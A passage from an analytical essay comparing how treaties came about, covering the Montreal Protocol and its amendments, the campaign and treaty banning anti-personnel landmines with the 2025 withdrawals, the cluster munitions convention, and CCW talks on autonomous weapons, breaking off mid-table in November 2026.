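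Germany then pressed the rest of the EC to go faster, against resistance from Britain and France. In March 1989 EC ministers agreed to ban the five CFCs covered by the protocol by 2000. A day later President Bush announced the same goal for the United States, provided that safe substitutes were available. Falkner gives Hoechst much of the credit for the European change. Hoechst's December announcement fits that account, but the company did not adopt its more ambitious target of 1995 until April, after the ministers had decided, so that target could have influenced only the later bargaining over dates.

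### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It required its parties to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The table shows the main changes for developed countries, while developing countries had later deadlines.

| Meeting | Rule for the main CFCs | Other important changes |
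|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut to 50% of the 1986 level by 1998 | Controls on three halons and on trade with non-parties |
| London, 1990 | **Phase-out by 2000** | A fund for developing countries; controls on methyl chloroform, a solvent |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | **Phase-out by 1996** | Halons to end by 1994; first binding phase-out of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Gradual reduction of HFCs |

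HCFCs and HFCs were the chemical industry's main replacements for CFCs. HCFCs are chemically similar to CFCs but do less damage to ozone, while HFCs do not deplete it because they contain no chlorine. The 1987 protocol did not restrict either group, and producers invested heavily in both.

Companies wanted different rules because they had made different investments. ICI bet on an early move to HFCs, while DuPont and Atochem also expanded HCFC production. European governments other than France then began to favour earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States, a near reversal of the two sides' positions on CFCs before 1987. In London in 1990 the parties set only a voluntary goal of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen the United States secured an exception that allowed HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030.

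The companies had less reason to delay the end of CFCs, and some moved ahead of the treaty. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the head of the EPA to speed up the American timetable. The company later planned to stop production in 1994, two years before the Copenhagen deadline. American carmakers objected that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners serviced with CFCs, and the US government had to ask DuPont to keep producing CFCs for another year.

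### Other explanations of the years 1986 to 1988

DuPont's commercial incentives existed long before it changed its position. Its CFC margins had been thin since the late 1970s, and it had known of possible substitutes for almost as long but had shelved them. The ozone hole better explains why regulation returned to the agenda in 1986, only three years after official forecasts had made the problem look small.

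The hole was also easy to grasp. Jehn draws on the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who argued that people could connect it with the shields they knew from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, and could respond by staying out of the sun. In 1986 David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned that without immediate cuts the world would face an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Scientists were still debating whether industrial chlorine or natural processes had caused the hole, so Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one.

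Fear of domestic regulation can explain why DuPont moved before its European competitors, whereas news of the ozone hole cannot, because it reached companies on both sides of the Atlantic. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already seen American companies lose sales to foreign ones after the aerosol ban. A treaty would bind its competitors too, and would probably be milder than a law drafted by the EPA.

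Diplomats made it possible for governments to respond quickly. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a case study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, traces their work to a meeting of like-minded countries in Norway in 1980. A UN working group began drafting a treaty in January 1982. The group could not agree on limits, so it settled for a framework, which became the Vienna Convention. Officials from Canada, the United States and four Nordic countries, known as the Toronto Group, proposed a resolution calling for a protocol to follow. Governments approved both the resolution and the convention in March 1985, weeks before news of the ozone hole.

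Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, then kept the talks moving. He declared that governments would sign a protocol in the autumn of 1987, met privately with reluctant delegates and used what they told him to draft his own proposals. The other explanations don't account for the mandate or the deadline.

The strongest evidence that scientific advisers set the pace comes from March 1988. Six months earlier, DuPont had opposed immediate reductions. That March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended cutting production, and within a week senior managers had decided to end it. The market had not changed enough in those few days to explain the timing.

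Falkner and Maxwell and Briscoe disagree about how conclusive the science was. Falkner argues that the panel did not prove that CFCs had caused the losses and did not prescribe a policy, so DuPont could have defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable precaution, as most CFC users did. Maxwell and Briscoe think that aircraft measurements published soon after the protocol was signed settled the link between chlorine and the Antarctic hole. On either reading, the proof came too late to explain the agreement of September 1987.

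The producers' decisions best explain what happened next. In 1987 companies and many officials still thought that CFCs had no substitute in some uses. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes on substitutes, so they depended on companies to say how fast they could phase out CFCs. Once DuPont and Hoechst had endorsed a phase-out, it was hard to argue that one was impossible. In 1989 a UNEP technology panel that included industry experts reported that countries could reduce the five CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. Negotiators in London then argued mainly about the date.

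The case is less clear for the original negotiation. DuPont announced its support a year before governments adopted the protocol, and three months before the first meeting of the working group that drafted it. This order fits the view that DuPont's support made agreement possible. But by then the mandate was in place and the EPA was pressing for deep cuts, and European producers still did not support the protocol when their governments signed it.

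### Trade limits and the extension to HFCs

A treaty among the main producers could still have failed if other countries had expanded their own CFC industries. The protocol therefore restricted trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products containing or made with them. A country that stayed out risked losing both its supply of CFCs and its export markets. Jehn, following the economist Scott Barrett, points out that the pressure to join grew as producing countries signed up, because outsiders had fewer places left to buy CFCs. It also helped that there were few producers, only 15 in the early years by one count in the Stimson Center study.

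Trade limits alone did not satisfy developing countries. They argued that industrialised countries, which consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, had caused the problem. In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, and the fund helped persuade China to join. But the wealthy countries refused to make companies license their technology, which protected the investments of DuPont and its competitors. Contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, and every state has now ratified the protocol.

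The parties later restricted HFCs, the industry's replacements, as well. HFCs spare the ozone layer, but many are greenhouse gases thousands of times more powerful than carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to reduce their production and consumption of HFCs in stages. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the treaty's administrative office, reports that worldwide production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties had met their first targets. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on a Multilateral Fund budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

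### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but CFCs already in the air take decades to disappear. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP assess the ozone layer every four years. In their last full assessment, from 2022, they projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

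The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress because it depends partly on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica and creates the conditions for ozone loss. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at its seasonal peak, and could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level.

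Space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could still delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research reported in *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

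## The view that public campaigns decide: landmines

Chemical companies could profit from replacing CFCs, but nobody stood to earn much from replacing anti-personnel mines, some of which cost only a few dollars each. Armies were the main opponents of a ban. They used mines to protect bases and borders, slow infantry and stop enemy engineers from clearing a path for tanks. Before the 1990s, few officers thought mines were less legitimate than rifles.

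In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price argued that campaigners had changed what governments considered acceptable, even though armies still thought landmines useful. He described four methods. Campaigners publicised the harm until governments had to respond, and they built networks across borders that included sympathetic officials. They also attached their demand to an older taboo, which Price called grafting. Finally, they asked governments to justify in public a practice they had not previously had to defend.

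Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that a new norm spreads slowly until about a third of states accept it, and then quickly, because the remaining governments want to belong to the respectable majority. By their count, the landmine ban reached this point in May 1997, when about 60 states supported it, and twice as many signed it that December. The count fits their theory, but we can't tell from it whether the later states were copying the earlier ones or had reached the same conclusion for their own reasons.

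### How campaigners made their case

Some of the first evidence came from surgeons. In the *British Medical Journal* in 1991, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver described more than 700 mine casualties from two Red Cross hospitals. A person who steps on a buried mine usually loses a foot or lower leg, and the blast drives soil, grass and pieces of shoe deep into the rest of the leg. Surgeons often have to amputate well above the visible wound and operate several times. The same year, two human rights groups, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. Many of the victims were farmers and children who had stepped on mines long after the soldiers had gone.

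Campaigners also used global figures, which were easy to repeat and hard to check. The ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. In the early 1990s the US State Department estimated that around 100 million mines were in the ground. It cut that estimate to between 60 and 70 million in 1998, after most of the treaty's first signatories had committed themselves.

Photographs of amputees made the statistics vivid, and survivors such as Tun Channareth of Cambodia travelled to conferences to speak to diplomats. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of television cameras. Mines suited such publicity because the injury is easy to recognise and the victim has usually done nothing more than walk to a field or a well.

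Campaigners also disputed the military value of landmines, because sympathy alone would not have answered the generals. The ICRC commissioned a retired British brigadier to study the use of mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. His study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), found that mines had rarely if ever decided the outcome, and that armies seldom laid and recorded them as their own manuals required. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in a newspaper advertisement that a ban would be militarily responsible. Ministers who wanted to overrule their own general staffs could now cite the views of other military officers.

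These military arguments complicate Price's claim. If officers came to believe that mines had little military value, then governments were giving up little, as they had with blinding lasers, and needed less shaming to accept a ban. But armies had laid millions of mines and still had huge stocks of them. Even if campaigners won partly by making a ban seem a smaller military sacrifice, they also made governments reconsider how much they would lose.

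Campaigners used grafting to link mines to poison gas and other weapons that governments already condemned. They called mines weapons of mass destruction in slow motion, because mines killed a few people at a time, but in dozens of countries and for decades. They also stressed that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, which placed it under the old rule against indiscriminate weapons. The comparison with gas was loose, since an army can fence and map a minefield, unlike a cloud of gas, though few armies did so.

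Campaigners kept public lists of governments that supported a ban, and in their newsletters they named the delegations that had obstructed the talks. A government that had been named could join the supporters by announcing that it backed a ban, which was easy to do but embarrassing to take back.

### From restrictions to a ban

The original CCW protocol on mines, adopted in 1980, prohibited indiscriminate use and required armies to record some of their minefields. It left states free to make and sell mines. It also did not apply to civil wars, where fighters laid many of the mines that were injuring civilians.

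Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Several fitted artificial limbs or cleared mines, so they could speak from experience. The same month, a law promoted by Senator Leahy and Representative Evans stopped US exports of anti-personnel mines. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995.

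The CCW review conference in Vienna adopted the laser protocol that autumn but deadlocked on mines, so it continued in Geneva in January and April 1996. The revised protocol of 3 May 1996 covered civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for detectors to find. Mines laid outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy themselves within 30 days, although the protocol allowed up to one in ten to fail. States could put off these technical requirements for nine years.

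The text disappointed supporters of a ban, who by then included around forty governments and had no prospect of winning over every party to the CCW. Canada invited them to a meeting in Ottawa that October. The fifty governments willing to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban took part in full, and 24 others could only observe. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised many of them by closing the meeting with the invitation that began the Ottawa Process.

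Self-selection continued through the following year. States that wanted a full role in the final negotiations at Oslo had to endorse a declaration issued in Brussels in June 1997, which committed them to a comprehensive ban. The rules at Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance. Delegates never needed to vote, but they knew that a small minority could be outvoted. The ICBL could attend the negotiations and speak.

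The United States joined the talks only in August 1997. It asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, and a definition that would exempt the anti-personnel mines it packed with its anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused. The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearbook of the ICBL's research arm, 122 states signed the treaty when it opened for signature in December.

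### Other reasons for the speed

Elections also changed governments' positions. Labour won in Britain in May 1997 and the Socialists won in France in June, and both new governments supported a full ban where their predecessors had hedged. However, Labour had promised a ban in its manifesto, so its victory is better seen as one way the campaign influenced government than as a rival explanation.

The end of the Cold War is a stronger rival explanation. NATO armies no longer expected to stop a Soviet advance across Germany, so mines were less useful to them in 1997 than a decade earlier. The list of countries that did not sign fits this explanation. It includes Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, most of which had tense land borders. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012, and Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012.

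Low military need therefore helps to predict which states joined, but it is less useful for explaining when they joined. In the spring of 1996, several years after the Cold War ended, many Western governments were still defending self-destructing mines as a sufficient answer. Over the next nineteen months, the military situation in Europe changed little, but public pressure, the number of declared supporters and the choice of forum all changed.

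### Anti-vehicle mines

Attempts to regulate anti-vehicle mines partly test this view. Like anti-personnel mines, they stay in the ground for years, and either a tank or a bus can set them off. The 1997 treaty does not cover them, even when they carry devices that explode if someone tries to move them. The revised CCW protocol of 1996 does little more. Its rule on detectable metal covers only anti-personnel mines, and it requires a self-destruct mechanism in anti-vehicle mines scattered by aircraft or artillery only "to the extent feasible".

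In 2001 the United States and Denmark, supported by about thirty states, proposed to close these gaps. Armies could have kept anti-vehicle mines as long as the mines were detectable and any laid outside marked areas would destroy or disable themselves. Government experts discussed the idea for five years. Russia, China and Pakistan were among the states that resisted, and the CCW review conference of November 2006 ended without a protocol. Twenty-five governments instead declared that they would follow similar rules voluntarily.

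Anti-vehicle mines hurt fewer people than anti-personnel mines, and the harm was less visible. They killed passengers in groups, in incidents that could look like any other roadside attack. Much of the damage was indirect, because one suspected mine could close a road to food trucks. No hospital study had shown the public a memorable injury typical of these mines.

Anti-vehicle mines also had greater military value. They can stop a tank, and no group of famous generals had declared them dispensable. But their value explains less than it seems to, because the proposal would have let armies keep them. Armies would have had to alter or replace old stocks and use mines that an enemy could find more easily. If asking little of armies were enough to produce quick agreement, these limits should have passed more easily than a total ban on anti-personnel mines.

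The ICBL put much more effort into banning anti-personnel mines than anti-vehicle mines, although some members, notably in Germany, wanted to include both. It had good reasons to choose the weapon with more victims and weaker military defenders, so those two differences partly explain the difference in effort. The forum differed too, because supporters of the anti-vehicle rules never took them outside the CCW. The comparison fits the view that campaigns matter, but it can't show that an equally large campaign against anti-vehicle mines would have succeeded.

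### Parties, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty has 162 parties, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News about that year's Landmine Monitor. The latest available stockpile figures are in Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), which lists 94 states that had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines, 2008 and 2010 respectively, and still had stocks.

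Casualties rose again in 2025, when at least 6,929 people were killed or injured, the most since 2020. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 10 per cent. Civilians made up about 84 per cent of the total. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties. Syria, also outside it, had 1,602, many of them people returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

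These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's success because they include anti-vehicle mines and other unexploded munitions. According to the 2025 edition, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024 and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. The figure for factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011. The treaty bans improvised mines that victims set off, but destroying government stockpiles does not stop armed groups from building them with materials such as fertiliser and pressure plates.

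Several governments outside the treaty still lay mines. Landmine Monitor reports extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, and some use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of planting new mines on their disputed frontier, a serious charge because both countries are parties to the treaty. Cambodia denied the accusation and said the mines were old. Thailand took the matter to the UN Secretary-General under the treaty's procedure for clarifying doubts about compliance.

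The stigma against landmines reached well beyond the countries that joined the treaty. Each year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty. In 1997, 142 states voted in favour and 18 abstained. In December 2024, 173 voted in favour, 14 abstained, and only Russia voted against. The United States abstained throughout, yet for many years it behaved almost as if it had joined. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) notes that it had made no new anti-personnel mines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

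### Five withdrawals

No party had left the treaty before 2025. On 18 March that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, citing the military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later. Article 20 requires a departing state to explain its reasons and wait six months.

The official notices for three of the five countries are the United Nations' *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland* (all 2025). For Estonia and Latvia, the table gives the dates recorded by Landmine Monitor and the reasons in the ministers' joint statement.

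| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Growing threat from Russia and Belarus; freedom to choose weapons |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The same |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion, strengthen deterrence and wear down enemy troops |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Readiness for a long, large-scale war; return of mines to its defences |
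| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | An enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" created by Polish restraint |

Lithuania's notice is the most detailed. In it, Lithuania points out that Ukraine's membership did not stop Russia from mining Ukrainian land. It also promises to fence, mark and record its own minefields and to keep to the revised CCW protocol of 1996, which ban supporters had rejected as too weak. Lithuania's defence ministry planned to begin formal talks on buying or making mines once the country had left, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025), and Finland and Poland also intend to produce them.

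Some of these countries' commanders had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal, and their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could have an equal or stronger effect. He added that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

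Ministers may have learned something from the fighting in Ukraine that these assessments had missed. Finland completed a new review in March 2025 but kept the results secret. Ministers may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would rule nothing out. Their statement of March 2025 supports this second explanation, because in it they spoke of giving their forces flexibility and freedom of choice and did not identify a gap that only mines could fill.

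The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the consensus that had made these mines "a symbol of inhumanity" was starting to fracture, and denied that any of them could be safe. The ICBL delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures and asked the five states to reverse their decisions, or at least not to make or use mines. Axworthy and twenty other public figures signed a joint appeal. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties expressed "regret" in their final report. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called this too weak.

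### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because Article 20 delays withdrawal by a state at war until the war is over. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that President Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. The government then suspended the treaty's operation instead, from 17 July, under the general law of treaties, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025).

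A draft Ukrainian law justified the suspension by arguing that Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 when it signed the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in the memorandum not to use force against Ukraine, so the law argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) disputes this and urges the other parties to declare that suspension is not permitted. Opponents of the suspension argue that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so its drafters plainly meant it to apply in war, including to a country under attack.

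Norway, Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia lodged formal objections (Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*, 2025). The December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound. The decision has had no visible practical effect. The United States had already sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in late 2024, and Landmine Monitor has found signs that Ukraine is using and making them.

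### A ban without Russia, China and the United States

The treaty was finished quickly and stayed strict because its supporters went ahead without the largest military powers. A text acceptable to the United States would have had an exception for Korea, and one acceptable to Russia or China would probably have resembled the protocol of May 1996. But without those powers, parties gave up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbours could keep. This hardly mattered to Canada or South Africa, but it mattered a great deal to Poland and Lithuania once Russia had invaded another party to the treaty.

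Russia's absence from the treaty cannot by itself explain the withdrawals, since Russia was already outside it when Lithuania joined in 2003 and when Finland and Poland joined in 2012. The perceived threat changed after they joined. A Russian signature might not have reassured them either, since Lithuania, in its withdrawal notice, accuses Russia of violating existing international obligations.

The five exits show how quickly a stigma can stop restraining a government that fears invasion. All five states had regularly voted for the annual UN resolution and had condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries urged every state to join the treaty without delay, and nine months later Finland gave notice to leave. So far no state far from Russia's borders has followed the five, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined.

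The United States never joined the treaty, and its voluntary restraint has also weakened. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled the Biden administration's limits on anti-personnel mines. Abramson reports that Hegseth's memo lets American commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty bans even though they are designed to stop working after a set time.

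## The view that the negotiating forum decides: cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

Supporters of the landmine ban finished their treaty quickly after they left the CCW, where any one state can block a decision. Many diplomats and campaigners conclude that speed depends above all on who has the power to block. They think that even a popular ban will stall in a forum that works by consensus, but that willing states can finish it quickly on their own if they accept that some important states will stay out.

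Cluster munitions are the best evidence for this view, because governments negotiated over them in two forums at nearly the same time. They agreed on a ban within fifteen months in one forum, but gave up after almost four years in the other, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2013, governments in the CCW took up autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks that followed have yet to produce a binding rule.

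### How one reluctant state controls a text

Suppose 100 states are negotiating, and each will accept a rule up to a certain strictness but would rather have no rule than a stricter one. If they are ranked from most to least willing to accept a strict rule, the 51st state sets the limit under simple majority voting, and the 67th sets it under a two-thirds requirement. Under consensus, the 100th state sets the limit, so if that state wants no rule, the forum adopts none.

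Real governments are less predictable than this. They trade favours and sometimes give way to embarrassment, as the United States did over blinding lasers. But the ranking explains why the least willing state can control a text without drafting any of it. The others know it can reject the final version, so they weaken their own proposals in advance. A government that is content with the existing law also loses little by blocking, because that law stays in place during the delay.

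A coalition that leaves a consensus forum usually allows decisions by majority and gives full rights in the negotiations only to states that accept the aim of a ban, which excludes the most reluctant states. The resulting treaty is stricter but has fewer members. Defenders of consensus reply that a modest rule accepted by every major army may protect more civilians than a strict one that those armies ignore.

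### Cluster munitions before 2006

Cluster munitions open in the air and can scatter hundreds of bomblets over an area larger than several football fields. Armies value them because a single round can hit troops, vehicles or guns whose exact position they don't know. Civilians in the area are at risk during the attack, and afterwards from the many bomblets that fail to explode and then act like landmines. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and as many as 80 million may have failed to go off.

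The seven states that proposed a ban on anti-personnel fragmentation weapons in 1974 had this war in mind. Their proposal failed, and the CCW of 1980 contained nothing on cluster munitions. After NATO used them in Kosovo in 1999, the ICRC called for a moratorium the following year. In November 2003 the parties to the CCW adopted their protocol on explosive remnants of war, which covers clearing unexploded weapons after a conflict but does not limit what armies may fire. Campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition the same month to seek such limits.

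In the summer of 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah in southern Lebanon. UN officials estimated that Israel had fired up to four million bomblets, about 90 per cent of them in the last three days, when a ceasefire was already expected. Perhaps a million lay unexploded in fields, orchards and gardens as families returned home.

The war also weakened the case for the main technical alternative to a ban. Several governments wanted to keep cluster munitions that rarely failed, and their model was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device and a failure rate of around 1 per cent in tests. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined places in Lebanon where M85s had landed and estimated in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that about 10 per cent had failed.

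### Fifteen months from Oslo to Dublin

The parties to the CCW met for a review conference in Geneva that November, three months after the ceasefire. According to the political scientists Rosert and Sauer in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), only 25 states supported a declaration presented by Sweden. The conference agreed to nothing more than further expert discussions. On its last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would invite interested states to Oslo to start work on a treaty. Supporters worried that too few states would come.

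Forty-nine states attended the Oslo conference in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania declined. Their declaration called for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording let governments with large stocks join the talks while hoping to keep some of their weapons. States spent most of the following year debating which weapons to ban, at meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington.

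Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other American allies pressed for exemptions and long transition periods. Most African, Latin American and Pacific states wanted a total ban. The organisers kept the Ottawa Process's approach to participation and voting for the final conference, held in Dublin in May 2008, which 107 states attended as full participants.

Britain arrived hoping to keep two types of cluster munition, including its own M85 shells. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up both. The conference agreed on the treaty that day and adopted it on 30 May without a vote. Brown's decision suggests that the forum did more than gather states that already agreed. Britain faced a deadline and could no longer rely on a veto, so it had to choose between joining its European allies and visibly staying out.

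### What the treaty leaves legal

The treaty covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic device that destroys it if it misses.
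- Each has an electronic feature that disables it if the first device fails.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell and the Swedish-French BONUS shell meet these conditions. Each releases two submunitions that search the ground for a vehicle as they fall. The American CBU-105 bomb uses similar sensors but releases 40 small warheads, so the treaty bans it. Negotiators rejected a simple limit on failure rates, largely because of the M85's performance in Lebanon.

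A state that stays out of treaty talks can't veto the text, but it can still influence participants that depend on it for their defence. The United States stayed away from the cluster munitions talks but warned its allies that a strict treaty could prevent them from fighting alongside American forces. Article 21 therefore allows parties to join military operations with states that use cluster munitions, provided that they don't use the weapons themselves or expressly request them when they control the choice of munitions.

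### The weaker protocol that failed in 2011

In November 2007, the CCW's parties responded to the Oslo Process by telling their experts to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions. These talks continued after the Dublin treaty was complete. The United States estimated that states outside that treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks, so even a partial CCW rule could have covered more weapons than the ban did.

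The draft presented to the review conference of November 2011 would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that had a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, and continued using many others for up to twelve years. The United States argued that the protocol would remove millions of old weapons from stockpiles that the Dublin treaty did not cover. Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition, arguing that no state should use humanitarian law to approve weapons that more than a hundred others had condemned. About fifty governments said they could not accept the text, and the conference ended without a protocol.

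Most of the opponents in 2011 supported a ban, which complicates the usual complaint that consensus rules serve the great powers. Under consensus, any government that prefers no agreement to the one on offer can block it. Because the Dublin treaty was already in force, its members could reject a weaker rule and still keep the stronger one.

### Use, transfers and a withdrawal

The Dublin treaty has 112 parties, most recently Vanuatu, a member since 1 March 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists 124 members, including twelve states that have signed but not ratified the treaty. The parties have destroyed more than a million stockpiled munitions, according to the ICRC. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have never joined.

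Their absence had consequences after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both sides have used cluster munitions there, and Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven American transfers of them to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. American law restricted exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, but President Biden waived the limit. The Pentagon said it would send shells with a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. Many of the shells were made after 1980, so the failed protocol's cut-off date would not have covered them.

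Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and in March 2025 the country became the first party to withdraw. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch, and the ICRC said that no state had ever before renounced a global humanitarian treaty. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but its government wanted the freedom to acquire them or to let allies use them on its territory. It pointed out that Estonia, Latvia and Poland had never joined the treaty. Within a year of Lithuania's withdrawal, all four countries and Finland had left the landmine treaty.

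Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish newspaper report on the Cluster Munition Coalition's yearly survey. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the total. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapons that year, and none had signed the treaty banning them. Parties to the treaty seem to keep their promise not to use the weapons, though many have had no recent war to test it.

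### Autonomous weapons in the consensus forum

The UN's expert on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, brought autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council in 2013. The same year, a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss the weapons. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. For years the group could only discuss the issue and report back. In 2019 its task was widened slightly to include considering "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for such weapons.

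Support for a treaty grew faster than the group's powers. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 CCW parties in favour of a ban in early 2020. By the middle of the November 2026 review conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures are not strictly comparable because a binding instrument could regulate these weapons without banning them all.

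In October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations on autonomous weapons and a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the CCW committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

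The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes to that proposal through the last two days:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol |
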